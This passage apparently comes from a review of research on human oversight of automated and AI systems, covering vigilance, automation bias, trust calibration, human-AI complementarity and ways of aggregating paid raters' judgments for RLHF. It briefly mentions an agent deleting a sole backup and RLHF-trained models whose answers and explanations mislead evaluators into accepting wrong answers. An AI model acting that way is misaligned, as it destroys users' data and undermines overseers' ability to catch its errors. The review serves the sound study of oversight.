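The engineer Mica Endsley gave researchers a way to measure part of what Bainbridge described. She defined situation awareness as having three levels: perceiving the relevant things around you, understanding what they mean, and anticipating what will happen next. Someone supervising a software agent might see that it has deleted a folder, understand that the folder held the only backup, and anticipate that the next command will destroy the original. A supervisor who notices only the deletion has no reason to stop the next command.

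People who leave the work to a machine can lose awareness of the situation and then struggle when they have to take over. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris tested it in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions with help from an expert system that ranged from none to full automation, and then the system failed. People who had relied on full automation took longer to make decisions on their own afterward. They could still perceive the information, but they understood it less well. The effect was smaller when people had kept more control, and Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working on the decisions to passively receiving answers.

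Something similar happened on Air France Flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the Airbus A330's airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The plane climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded for nearly a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. The plane hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

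The crew knew at once that the autopilot had disconnected, but noticing the failure was not enough to recover from it. They did not understand what the plane was doing, and they had very little training in flying by hand at high altitude. French investigators also pointed to confusing instrument indications and poor coordination in the cockpit, so it is unclear how much of the accident was due to automation.

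### Which remedies work?

Breaks are the best-supported treatment for the vigilance decrement. In one of the early experiments that Klein and Feltmate review, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Rotating people between monitoring and other work should help for the same reason, but whoever takes over needs time to understand the situation, as Bainbridge's plant operators did. Harmful actions also remain just as rare under rotation, so a rested auditor may be just as reluctant to flag them.

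The low-prevalence effect is harder to reduce. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven changes, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback into long periods of rare targets without feedback. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms, as one would expect if the bursts had changed their criterion but not their sensitivity. In the example above, this would move the reluctant reviewer back toward the first row of the table.

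Managers can also plant test cases in ordinary work. To make 5% of the actions in the example harmful, they would need to add about 500 fake ones, so nearly all the harmful actions the reviewer caught would be fake. The evidence for this remedy is mixed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) presents it as promising after many other remedies had failed, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over screening the images twice. Planted cases also help employers estimate how many real problems the reviewers miss, which employers usually don't know otherwise.

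Paying people more for finding rare targets helps somewhat, although rarity had a stronger influence than reward in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*. Experimenters have also told people they had missed targets when they hadn't. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which exaggerated feedback about misses made people too ready to report cancer. An employer who did this would be lying to staff, who might stop believing the feedback.

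Adaptive automation, which hands work back to people at intervals, comes close to Bainbridge's suggestion of regular manual control. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested it in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996). Participants in a flight simulator flew and managed fuel while an automated system handled the engines, and at first they missed most of its failures. Some then took over the engine task for ten minutes, and after handing it back they detected more failures than participants who had never taken over. The experiment lasted only 90 minutes, so it did not show whether the benefit would last through months of routine work.

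### Recent work on overseeing AI

Research on AI oversight has begun to use these ideas, but so far more often in frameworks and interface design than in long experiments on vigilance. Gaube and colleagues list handover, in which a person takes control when an AI system fails, as one way oversight can reduce harm, and they say safe handover requires situation awareness. They treat error detection separately because it also depends on whether the errors are visible and whether the overseer can do anything about them.

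Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), asked people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science to check an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers on paper, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or on the kinds of mistakes they thought the system was likely to make. Both approaches miss unexpected errors in cases that look easy. The sessions were workshops about what overseers need from an interface, so they provide little evidence about how many errors people miss or how performance changes over a working day.

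Many AI developers would use an automated filter to choose which actions people review. Suppose a filter passes on 100 of the 10,000 actions in the example, including 9 of the 10 harmful ones. Then 9% of the actions the reviewer sees are harmful, instead of 0.1%, and Caruso and colleagues' results suggest that she will be much less reluctant to flag a harmful one. She also has time to read each case properly. But she never sees the tenth harmful action, and she may trust the filter's ranking more than she should, which is a form of automation bias.

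Researchers can't predict from Mackworth's clock test or a luggage-screening game how often a reviewer of AI agent logs would be right, or how long she could stay accurate. To find out, they would have to give reviewers realistic logs with known faults, vary how common the faults are and how long the shifts last, and count the misses. This is close to the study of rater shifts that would have fitted poorly into Open Philanthropy's 2025 request for proposals.

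## When do people rely too much or too little on automated advice?

A reviewer whose filter picks out 100 suspicious actions still has to decide how much to trust its ranking. Anyone who oversees one system with help from another has to decide in each case whether to follow the advice or overrule it. Researchers use the term "appropriate reliance" for following the advice when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

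Reducing overreliance on automated advice tends to increase underreliance, and vice versa. If a company tells its reviewers alarming stories about AI errors, they will probably overrule more of the wrong advice, but also more of the right advice.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and the Honeywell researcher Victor Riley named two failures, misuse and disuse. They defined use as an operator's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped.

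Parasuraman and Riley said that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that they often occur because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the problem is. Suppose an alarm catches 80% of harmful actions and goes off for only 2% of harmless ones. If one action in a thousand is harmful, about 25 of every 26 alarms are false. An engineer who keeps finding nothing wrong has some reason to ignore the alarm or turn it off.

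Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a job without enough regard for how people will do the remaining work. The operator's role is then a by-product of the automation, much as Bainbridge described. For example, if a company installs a coding agent and requires one engineer to approve hundreds of its commands a day, the engineer will probably start approving them without reading them. This is misuse, but the company made it likely by designing the job that way.

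### Trust calibration

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on why people rely on machines. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help you achieve your goals when you are uncertain and vulnerable. Trust often goes together with reliance, which is a behaviour, but an operator who trusts a system may still not rely on it if there is no time to switch it on.

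Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust, or expecting more of a system than it can deliver, leads to misuse, while distrust, or expecting too little, leads to disuse. Lee and See mention the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let a faulty navigation system take it off course until it ran aground, and paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

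A person can trust a system about the right amount on average and still rely on it too much or too little in particular cases. Suppose a coding assistant is right 95% of the time about web pages but only 55% of the time about database changes, and an engineer trusts it about equally on both. The engineer will waste time checking web pages and let bad database changes through. Lee and See would say the engineer's trust lacks functional specificity, because it does not distinguish between the system's functions. Trust can also lack temporal specificity, for instance if the engineer trusts the assistant just as much after an update has made it worse. And it can have poor resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust.

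People base their trust on a system's performance (what it has done), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why somebody built it). Trust that rests on only one of these can be volatile. Most people who oversee a language model know little about how it produces a particular answer, so their trust depends heavily on its past performance, which they can judge only from the errors they have noticed.

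Making overseers more suspicious of automation would not necessarily improve their oversight. In one experiment that Lee and See review, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency toward automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, compared with 18.7% for people who scored low. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the circumstances, though they say this needs further study.

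### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice over other available evidence. The European Union's AI Act mentions it by name. Much of the early evidence comes from the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka and their colleagues, who distinguished two errors. An omission error happens when a person overlooks a problem because the automated aid did not report it. A commission error happens when a person follows an automated instruction without checking it, or despite contrary readings from other instruments.

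*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students in a simple flight simulator. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that displayed a message when one of these events occurred, telling them which button to press.

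The eight flights, each a little more than eight minutes long, included 100 events. The aid displayed nothing for six of the events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters told the students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake, but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events that the aid did not report | 2.44 of 6 (41%) | 0.18 of 6 (3%) |
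| Wrong instructions followed | 3.92 of 6 (65%) | none given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Because both groups faced the same six unreported events, the difference between 41% and 3% is good evidence that the aid made people less watchful. Almost a quarter of the students who had it followed all six wrong instructions. On average they estimated that it reported about 81% of events, when it reported 94%, so they did not think it was infallible. But students who saw the aid as taking over responsibility for the map and gauges made more errors of both kinds.

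The last row of the table shows that students with the aid did better overall, because it helped with the other 88 events, on which it was right. These students responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events. They responded wrongly to about five events on which the aid was right, and correctly to between five and six of the twelve on which it was wrong. Their checking therefore added almost nothing to the aid's accuracy, although anyone who read the gauges carefully could have caught all twelve mistakes.

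A second experiment tested some obvious remedies. Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, in which the second person helped monitor the instruments while doing multiplication problems. Having a second person made no significant difference to either kind of error, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction or telling people during training that they must verify every instruction. Explaining the two errors and how to prevent them helped somewhat. People who received this training followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after normal training, but they missed about as many unreported events as everyone else.

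Professional pilots also make these mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a false message reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs of fire to check, but virtually all of them shut down an engine. The same pilots wrote in a questionnaire afterward that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, so they had not followed the rule they endorsed. Some may have acted out of caution, since ignoring a real fire could be worse than losing an engine.

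Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Skitka's second experiment is compatible with this if "prevent" means eliminate, because the trained students still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. Parasuraman and Manzey thought attention explained much of the bias. People monitor automation worst when other tasks compete for their attention, as the joystick did in the simulator. An employer might therefore achieve more by removing some of an overseer's other duties than by adding a training course.

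Emphasising responsibility may not help either. According to BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, people who used an AI tool to assess job candidates did no better when researchers stressed that the final decision was theirs. Showing them ratings on several factors instead of a single score did help. The article also describes 40 clinicians who looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with AI, and automation bias accounted for almost half of the remaining mistakes. A hospital would be foolish to give up that improvement because of the bias, but would have good reason to look for ways to reduce the bias.

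### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

People sometimes rely too little on automated advice. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave people a choice between a statistical algorithm and a human forecaster. People who had seen the algorithm perform were less willing to use it, even if they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

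The comparison was between people who had seen the algorithm make errors and people who had not, so it does not show that people dislike algorithms in general. In other experiments, people estimating quantities or making forecasts gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Psychologists call this algorithm appreciation. The effect was weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters discounted the algorithm's advice, which made them less accurate.

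People are more likely to trust automated advice when they have not seen the system fail and do not consider themselves experts on the subject. They are more likely to distrust it after seeing it make a mistake, or when they have their own opinion. Someone overseeing a language model could react in both ways. If the model misspells a customer's name, the overseer may stop trusting it on tasks it does well. If it writes a program that crashes only when an email address is missing, the overseer may not notice and may keep trusting its code.

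In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same three researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and the size of the adjustment allowed hardly mattered. Their forecasts also improved, because the algorithm was better at the task than they were. Giving overseers a little control may make them accept a system more readily, but if it also makes them less inclined to check the system, they may catch fewer errors.

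### Complementarity

People who pair a human overseer with an AI system often hope that each will catch the other's mistakes. Complementarity means that the two together are more accurate than either alone. This is a stricter test than whether the AI helps the person.

Suppose a person answers 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and an AI system answers 80% correctly. When the person sees the AI's advice and makes the final decision, they get 76% right. The advice improved the person's accuracy by six percentage points, but the AI alone would have answered four more questions in every hundred correctly.

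To see how this can happen, suppose the two make their mistakes independently. Out of 100 questions, the average results would be as follows.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 56 | 14 |
| Person wrong | 24 | 6 |

The person and the AI agree on 62 of the 100 questions, and 56 of those answers are correct. They disagree on the other 38, where the AI is right 24 times and the person 14 times. If the person sides with the AI in 60% of the disagreements, regardless of which of them is right, the team will on average get 14.4 of those 24 questions right and 5.6 of those 14. With the 56 correct answers they agreed on, the team gets 76 questions right.

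Always siding with the AI would produce 80 correct answers. To do better, the person has to overrule the AI in more cases where it is wrong than where it is right. For instance, if they overruled it in 4 of the 24 disagreements where it was right and 6 of the 14 where it was wrong, the team would get 82. A person who always knew which of them to believe would get 94. This large potential gain depends on knowing when to disagree, which is a different skill from answering the questions.

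As an AI becomes more accurate, it gets harder for a person reviewing its answers to improve on them. An AI that is right 99% of the time makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 answers. A reviewer who wrongly overrules 1% of its correct answers adds about 10 mistakes, and so has to correct all of the AI's mistakes to match the accuracy it would have had without review.

Accuracy is not always the right measure, because a missed harmful action can do far more damage than a false alarm. A human overseer who makes more mistakes than they correct could still be worth having if the ones they correct are much more serious.

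### How often do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The meta-analysis reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

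On average, a person and an AI together did better than the person alone (g = 0.64, a medium to large effect) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, a small effect). Results varied greatly between experiments, so a manager could not use these averages to predict how a particular team would do.

Combining a person and an AI usually beat either alone when the person was more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46), but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

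| Task | Person | AI | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. People who could barely tell a fake review from a real one had little basis for deciding when the AI was wrong. This is discouraging for scalable oversight, which is meant for tasks where the AI does better than the person. But the experiments being compared also differed in other ways, and the analysis did not test the hypothesis about self-knowledge.

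Combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone when the task was to choose between fixed options (g = −0.27). They seemed to do better than either alone when the task was to create something, such as a text or image (g = 0.19), but only 34 of the 370 results concerned such tasks, and the gain could have been due to chance. Rating an answer and approving a command are both choices between fixed options.

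In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice and the person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average result was positive, but three experiments are too few to support a firm conclusion. The analysis therefore provides much more evidence about AI advice than about other ways of combining people with AI. It also left out tasks that neither people nor AI could do alone, which could include some of the most interesting cases for scalable oversight.

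### Does the pattern hold for language models?

Most of the AI systems in those experiments were older programs that classified images or made predictions. A language model can answer questions about its advice and argue for it, so the results might have been different with one. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave doctors difficult diagnostic cases and let half of the doctors use GPT-4. Those with access did not diagnose significantly better than the others, while GPT-4 on its own scored higher than either group.

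Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, looked for the same pattern in 420 papers about generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is lower than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so it is not evidence of a decline.

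Most experimenters had not measured the AI by itself, so only 171 of the 1,955 results could be used for the second comparison, which a company needs to judge whether its human overseers would improve on the AI's own answers. The analysis included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the experiments must have used models that developers have since replaced.

The method also calls for caution, because AI agents searched for the papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each step and had an agent from a different family of models check more, but they acknowledge that related errors could have escaped both checks. Their result is still credible, mainly because it agrees with the 2024 analysis, which people did by hand on different experiments.

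Combinations of a person and an AI did better, by both measures, when each handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea to test, because the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

### Explanations

An explanation should help people notice when the AI is wrong. If a system labels a hotel review fake because it mentions the swimming pool, a person can see that this is a poor reason.

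In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested whether an AI's explanations improve joint decisions when the person and the AI are similarly accurate. Participants judged whether product reviews were positive or negative, or answered law school admission test questions. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not increase the advantage. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

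The meta-analyses seem to conflict on whether explanations help. In the 2024 meta-analysis, explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In the 2026 one, teams that received explanations improved more over people working alone than teams that didn't. The 2026 result could reflect a real advantage of language models, which can give explanations in ordinary language, but it could also occur without people getting any better at recognising mistakes.

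In the example with 100 questions, suppose explanations persuade the person to side with the AI in 90% of disagreements instead of 60%. The team's score rises from 76 to 79, but the person corrects only 1.4 of the AI's 20 mistakes, down from 5.6. The explanations have helped if the company wants as many right answers as possible, but they have made the person much less useful if the company employs them to catch the AI's mistakes. An experiment on explanations therefore needs to report separately how often people accept right and wrong advice.

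In experiments by Wen and colleagues, training language models on human approval led people to accept more wrong answers. Such training may also make the models' explanations more convincing than they should be.

### Making people commit first

Another remedy, called cognitive forcing, makes people think about a case before they can rely on the advice. In the usual version, people give their own answer first, then see the AI's answer and can change their mind. A designer could instead make people wait before the advice appears, or show it only if they ask for it.

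Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested all three in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace so that the meal had fewer carbohydrates. Those who used the cognitive forcing designs still followed wrong advice sometimes, but less often than those who simply received the advice with an explanation. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who do not.

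These drawbacks matter for a company that pays people to review AI outputs all day. Answering every question before seeing the AI's answer takes longer, which removes much of the reason for having an assistant. Reviewers who dislike the procedure can also enter any first answer just to get to the advice. A company could save time by asking for a first answer only in the riskiest cases, or in a random sample, which would also let it measure how accurate its reviewers are without help.

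Cognitive forcing cannot give a person knowledge they lack. In the example with 100 questions, the person's first answers are right 70% of the time, so a disagreement is a sign that the AI may be wrong. If the person were only guessing, they would disagree with the AI more often, but the AI would be no more likely to be wrong when they disagreed than when they agreed.

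## How can reliable judgments be collected from many paid raters?

The person in the last example answers 70% of the questions correctly without help. An employer who cannot make that person more accurate can hire several people and combine their answers. Researchers in crowdsourcing and annotation studied how to do this long before anyone trained a language model on human feedback. They usually assumed that any single rater might be careless, confused or mistaken.

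### Majority votes

Suppose three raters each judge whether a program works. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so one rater's error makes the others no more likely to err. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has a probability of

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

But raters who look at the same screen often make the same mistakes. Suppose every rater misjudges the same fifth of the programs, perhaps because those programs crash only on unusual input, and is right 87.5% of the time about the rest. Each rater is still right 70% of the time overall, but voting helps much less.

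| Raters voting | Majority right, independent mistakes | Majority right, a fifth of programs fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 77% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 11 | 92% | 80% |

With these shared mistakes, no number of raters can get above 80%. If raters shared all their mistakes, a hundred would be no better than one.

Voting can make judgments worse when most raters are wrong. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators accepted about 70% of a trained model's wrong answers about long texts. If each evaluator independently had a 70% chance of accepting each wrong answer, a majority of three would accept about 78% of them.

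AISI treats systematic error as a separate problem from noise. Its agenda includes the question of whether developers would get better training signals by giving more weight to confident raters, pooling several raters' judgments, or letting raters discuss an answer before they rate it. Discussion can alert the group to a bug that only one rater noticed, but it can also spread a confident rater's mistake, and the raters' judgments are no longer independent.

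### The Dawid-Skene model

A simple vote counts careful and careless raters equally. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate how reliable each rater is without knowing any of the right answers. Many researchers still used it as the baseline for new methods in 2018, according to *Fast Dawid-Skene*, a paper from that year.

The model represents each rater with a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities that the rater will choose each label, given the true label (*Analysis of Minimax Error Rate for Crowdsourcing*, 2018).

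1. Take the majority vote on each program as a first guess at the truth.
2. Treat those guesses as correct, and count how often each rater recognised a working program and how often each recognised a crashing one.
3. Estimate every program's label again, this time giving more weight to the raters who now look more reliable. The result is a probability that the program works.
4. Repeat the second and third steps with the new probabilities until the estimates settle.

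Suppose one rater is currently estimated to be right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time. The first says a program crashes, and the other two say it works. These three answers have a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the program crashes and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it works. If half of all programs crash, the chance that this one does is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036), or 80%, so the method labels it as crashing even though most of the raters said it works.

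The confusion matrix also helps with raters who approve too much. For example, a rater might approve 95% of working programs and 60% of crashing ones. Her approval is weak evidence that a program works, because she is only about 1.6 times as likely to approve a working program as a crashing one. But she rejects 40% of crashing programs and only 5% of working ones, so her rejection is strong evidence of a crash.

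A full table needs a lot of data because it requires estimating two numbers per rater when there are two labels and 20 when there are five. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that the full model often overfits small datasets, and describes a simpler version with one accuracy figure per rater. Other researchers extended the model by also estimating how difficult each item is.

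The Dawid-Skene model assumes that raters make mistakes independently. That assumption fails if, for example, three raters trust programs with tidy comments while a fourth runs the code. When a faulty program has tidy comments, the three outvote her. Because the method starts from the majority's answer, it counts her correct judgments as errors and gives her less weight in the next round. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) notes that majority voting holds up better than the Dawid-Skene method when the model's assumptions are wrong, but in this example majority voting would also give the wrong answer.

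### Gold questions and agreement

Employers can screen raters with gold questions, which are items with known answers, used as an entrance test or mixed in with ordinary work. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well language models follow instructions, screened 50 people with ten pairs of answers, each with one clearly better answer. Applicants had to get at least nine right, and 16 were hired. Someone who is right 70% of the time has about a 15% chance of passing such a test, compared with 91% for someone who is right 95% of the time.

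Easy questions mainly test whether raters are paying attention. The employer needs a trustworthy answer key for harder questions, and one may not exist for the tasks that scalable oversight is meant for.

Without an answer key, researchers often measure how much raters agree. Two people who each approve 90% of programs at random will agree 82% of the time, so a raw percentage can be misleading. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

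κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

The two random raters have a kappa of zero, and perfect agreement gives a kappa of one. But a high kappa does not show that raters are right. Two raters who both judge programs by their comments could agree every time, even when they both wrongly approve a program that crashes. Raters who are usually right can also disagree often, since two independent raters who are each right 70% of the time about a yes-or-no question agree only 58% of the time.

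### Dividing the work into steps

Voting works when the possible answers are few and fixed, but two raters asked to find all the faults in a document may return entirely different lists. *Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) describes an add-in for Microsoft Word that sent text to paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small tasks. About 30% of the workers' results on open-ended tasks were poor. One worker added only a single letter to a paragraph full of errors, and another who was asked to reword a phrase supplied ten near-synonyms in a row.

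Their remedy was a workflow they named Find-Fix-Verify.

1. **Find.** Up to ten workers mark passages that need attention. The software keeps those that at least 20% of the workers marked.
2. **Fix.** Three to five workers each rewrite one of these passages. They can see the whole paragraph but can edit only the marked part.
3. **Verify.** Three to five new workers vote on the rewrites. Nobody who wrote one may vote.

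Separating the first two steps matters because a lazy worker who can choose which error to correct will choose the easiest.

Bernstein and colleagues tested the workflow on five texts containing 49 errors. It caught 33 and corrected 29, although 45% of the individual rewrites were ungrammatical. Microsoft Word's checker found 15. Together they found 82% of the errors, because they tended to catch different ones. The researchers did not compare the workflow with a single proofreader paid the same total, so the results do not show that splitting the job was the best use of the budget.

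Verification worked less well when the task was to shorten text. Workers proposed 126 cuts, of which 37 were ungrammatical. The voters caught 19 of these, about half, and also rejected 15 grammatical cuts. Workers may still be better at checking text than at writing it, as Bernstein and colleagues thought.

Later systems divided larger jobs among workers. In CrowdForge (2011), some workers outlined an encyclopedia article, others collected facts for each heading, and others turned the facts into prose. Readers rated the resulting articles higher than articles that individual workers wrote for similar pay. Turkomatic (2012) asked the workers themselves to plan how to divide a job. This only partly succeeded without supervision, and the results improved substantially when the person who requested the work changed the plan.

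### The case against fixed workflows

Soylent's workers sometimes made cuts that did not fit together. In one sentence, a worker cut the main phrase and another cut the parenthetical that matched it, because neither could see the other's edits. A larger job has many more such dependencies between edits, and workflow designers would find it hard to foresee them all.

One response was to hire more skilled workers. In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues organised paid experts into sequences of linked tasks for work such as design and engineering, with software managing the handoffs. But Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein later found limits to this approach too, when they studied 22 workers in six online web development teams for *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2018). The workflows helped the teams coordinate, but often stopped them from changing their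 plans when they learned something new. The researchers argued that all sufficiently complex work needs such changes, so this may be a fundamental limit of fixed workflows.

Six case studies cannot show how often workflows fail, and these teams were building software rather than judging it, but an auditor could run into the same difficulty. Suppose a company divides a security review into twenty checks and gives each to a different person. The person doing the third check finds a strange network connection, which matters only if another part of the code reads customers' passwords, so someone has to be free to look at both, even if the plan didn't call for it. The nonprofit Ought later experimented with splitting hard questions among people who never saw the whole question, which makes this kind of adaptation even harder.

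### What disagreement means

Dawid and Skene's method assumes that each item has one true label. This is reasonable when raters judge whether a program crashes, but less so when they judge whether a joke is offensive or advice is too blunt.

Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015) that there is often no single correct label. In their work on medical texts, disagreement among raters often indicated that a sentence was ambiguous or that the categories fitted it badly. Settling such cases by majority vote discards this information.

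Disagreement can also depend on who is judging. In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon, Lam and colleagues trained a model to predict how individual annotators would judge online comments. A moderator could then choose a jury's make-up, for example by requiring half its members to belong to the group a comment insults, and the model predicted the jury's verdict. The juries that practitioners chose changed 14% of the outcomes.

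RLHF has no comparable step. If half of the raters strongly prefer answer A and half strongly prefer B, the reward model gives the two answers equal scores, as it would if every rater were indifferent. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the average preference may be the wrong target and suggested giving more weight to members of a minority group when a text disproportionately affects them.

Some disagreement among raters is noise, since raters do misread questions and rush, so a developer can't count every dissenting label as a perspective. To tell the two apart, the developer has to ask several people about the same item and preferably ask them why they answered as they did. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang et al., 2024) did some of this and traced most of the disagreements it examined to causes other than rater error, such as unclear requests and different tastes in style.

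### Pay, instructions and pressure

Paying raters more does not reliably improve their judgments. Bernstein and colleagues paid a few cents per task, and said that in their experience paying less slowed the work without lowering its quality. Mason and Watts (2009) found that higher pay led workers to do more tasks, but not to do them better. Bonuses for accuracy are more promising. Ho and colleagues (2015) found that these bonuses improved work such as proofreading, where extra effort finds more errors. These studies all used short tasks, so they provide little evidence about whether low pay drives good raters away over several months.

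Small changes in instructions can alter what crowd workers produce, according to earlier findings cited by Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues in *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023). In *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2023), Parmar and colleagues found that annotators tend to copy patterns from the examples in their instructions, so those patterns become over-represented in the data.

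OpenAI changed its instructions to raters during the InstructGPT project. For potentially harmful requests, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same rater could therefore prefer one answer in training and the other in the evaluation, even if her opinion of both answers had stayed the same.

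Employers and their clients also influence raters' judgments. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) observed and interviewed workers at annotation companies in Argentina and Bulgaria. Clients decided what the categories meant, and managers passed these interpretations on to annotators, who learned to apply them even where they would have judged differently. High agreement among raters in such a workplace may therefore reflect obedience. The study was qualitative and did not measure how many labels would have changed if annotators had used their own judgment.

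### What RLHF took over and what it left out

The InstructGPT project used several of these practices. Ouyang and colleagues selected contractors partly by how often they agreed with the researchers on a test task, trained them, wrote detailed instructions, and answered questions in a shared chat room. They kept the team to about 40 contractors to allow close communication.

The screened raters who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, a kappa of about 0.45 if chance agreement is 50%. Another group, hired without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. So there is no sign that screening raised agreement, although the test also had other purposes, such as finding people who could recognise harmful outputs.

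To save money, the project had only one contractor label most comparisons. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons, but all 36 come from one person on one occasion. When Ouyang and colleagues treated such comparisons as separate data points, the reward model overfitted, so they processed each ranking as a unit.

Labelling each item only once is defensible because it covers more situations for the same money. A developer who can afford 30,000 rankings can collect one for each of 30,000 prompts or three for each of 10,000. Random errors also partly cancel out during training. But with only one label per item, the developer cannot see where raters disagree or use the Dawid-Skene method, which compares overlapping labels. AISI also asks whether letting raters think longer improves training enough to make up for the smaller number of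 judgments.

To check whether their results depended on particular raters, Ouyang and colleagues divided the raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of raters in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of raters in the remaining group with 69.6% accuracy. This shows that the models had learned more than individual quirks, but the test would not reveal a mistake shared by all five groups.

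The team also said the effects of different instructions and interfaces needed more study, and called the design of interfaces for giving feedback "an interesting human-computer interaction problem".

Later work found the same weaknesses in human preference data. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the method, reports that even screened raters may agree little with one another or with researchers. In HREF, where four people judged each pair of answers for $16 an hour, agreement ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across task categories. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) that preference ratings gave too little weight to factual accuracy. Raters also noticed fewer factual errors in assertively worded answers, and a vote cannot remove an error that raters share.

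### Expert raters and AI raters

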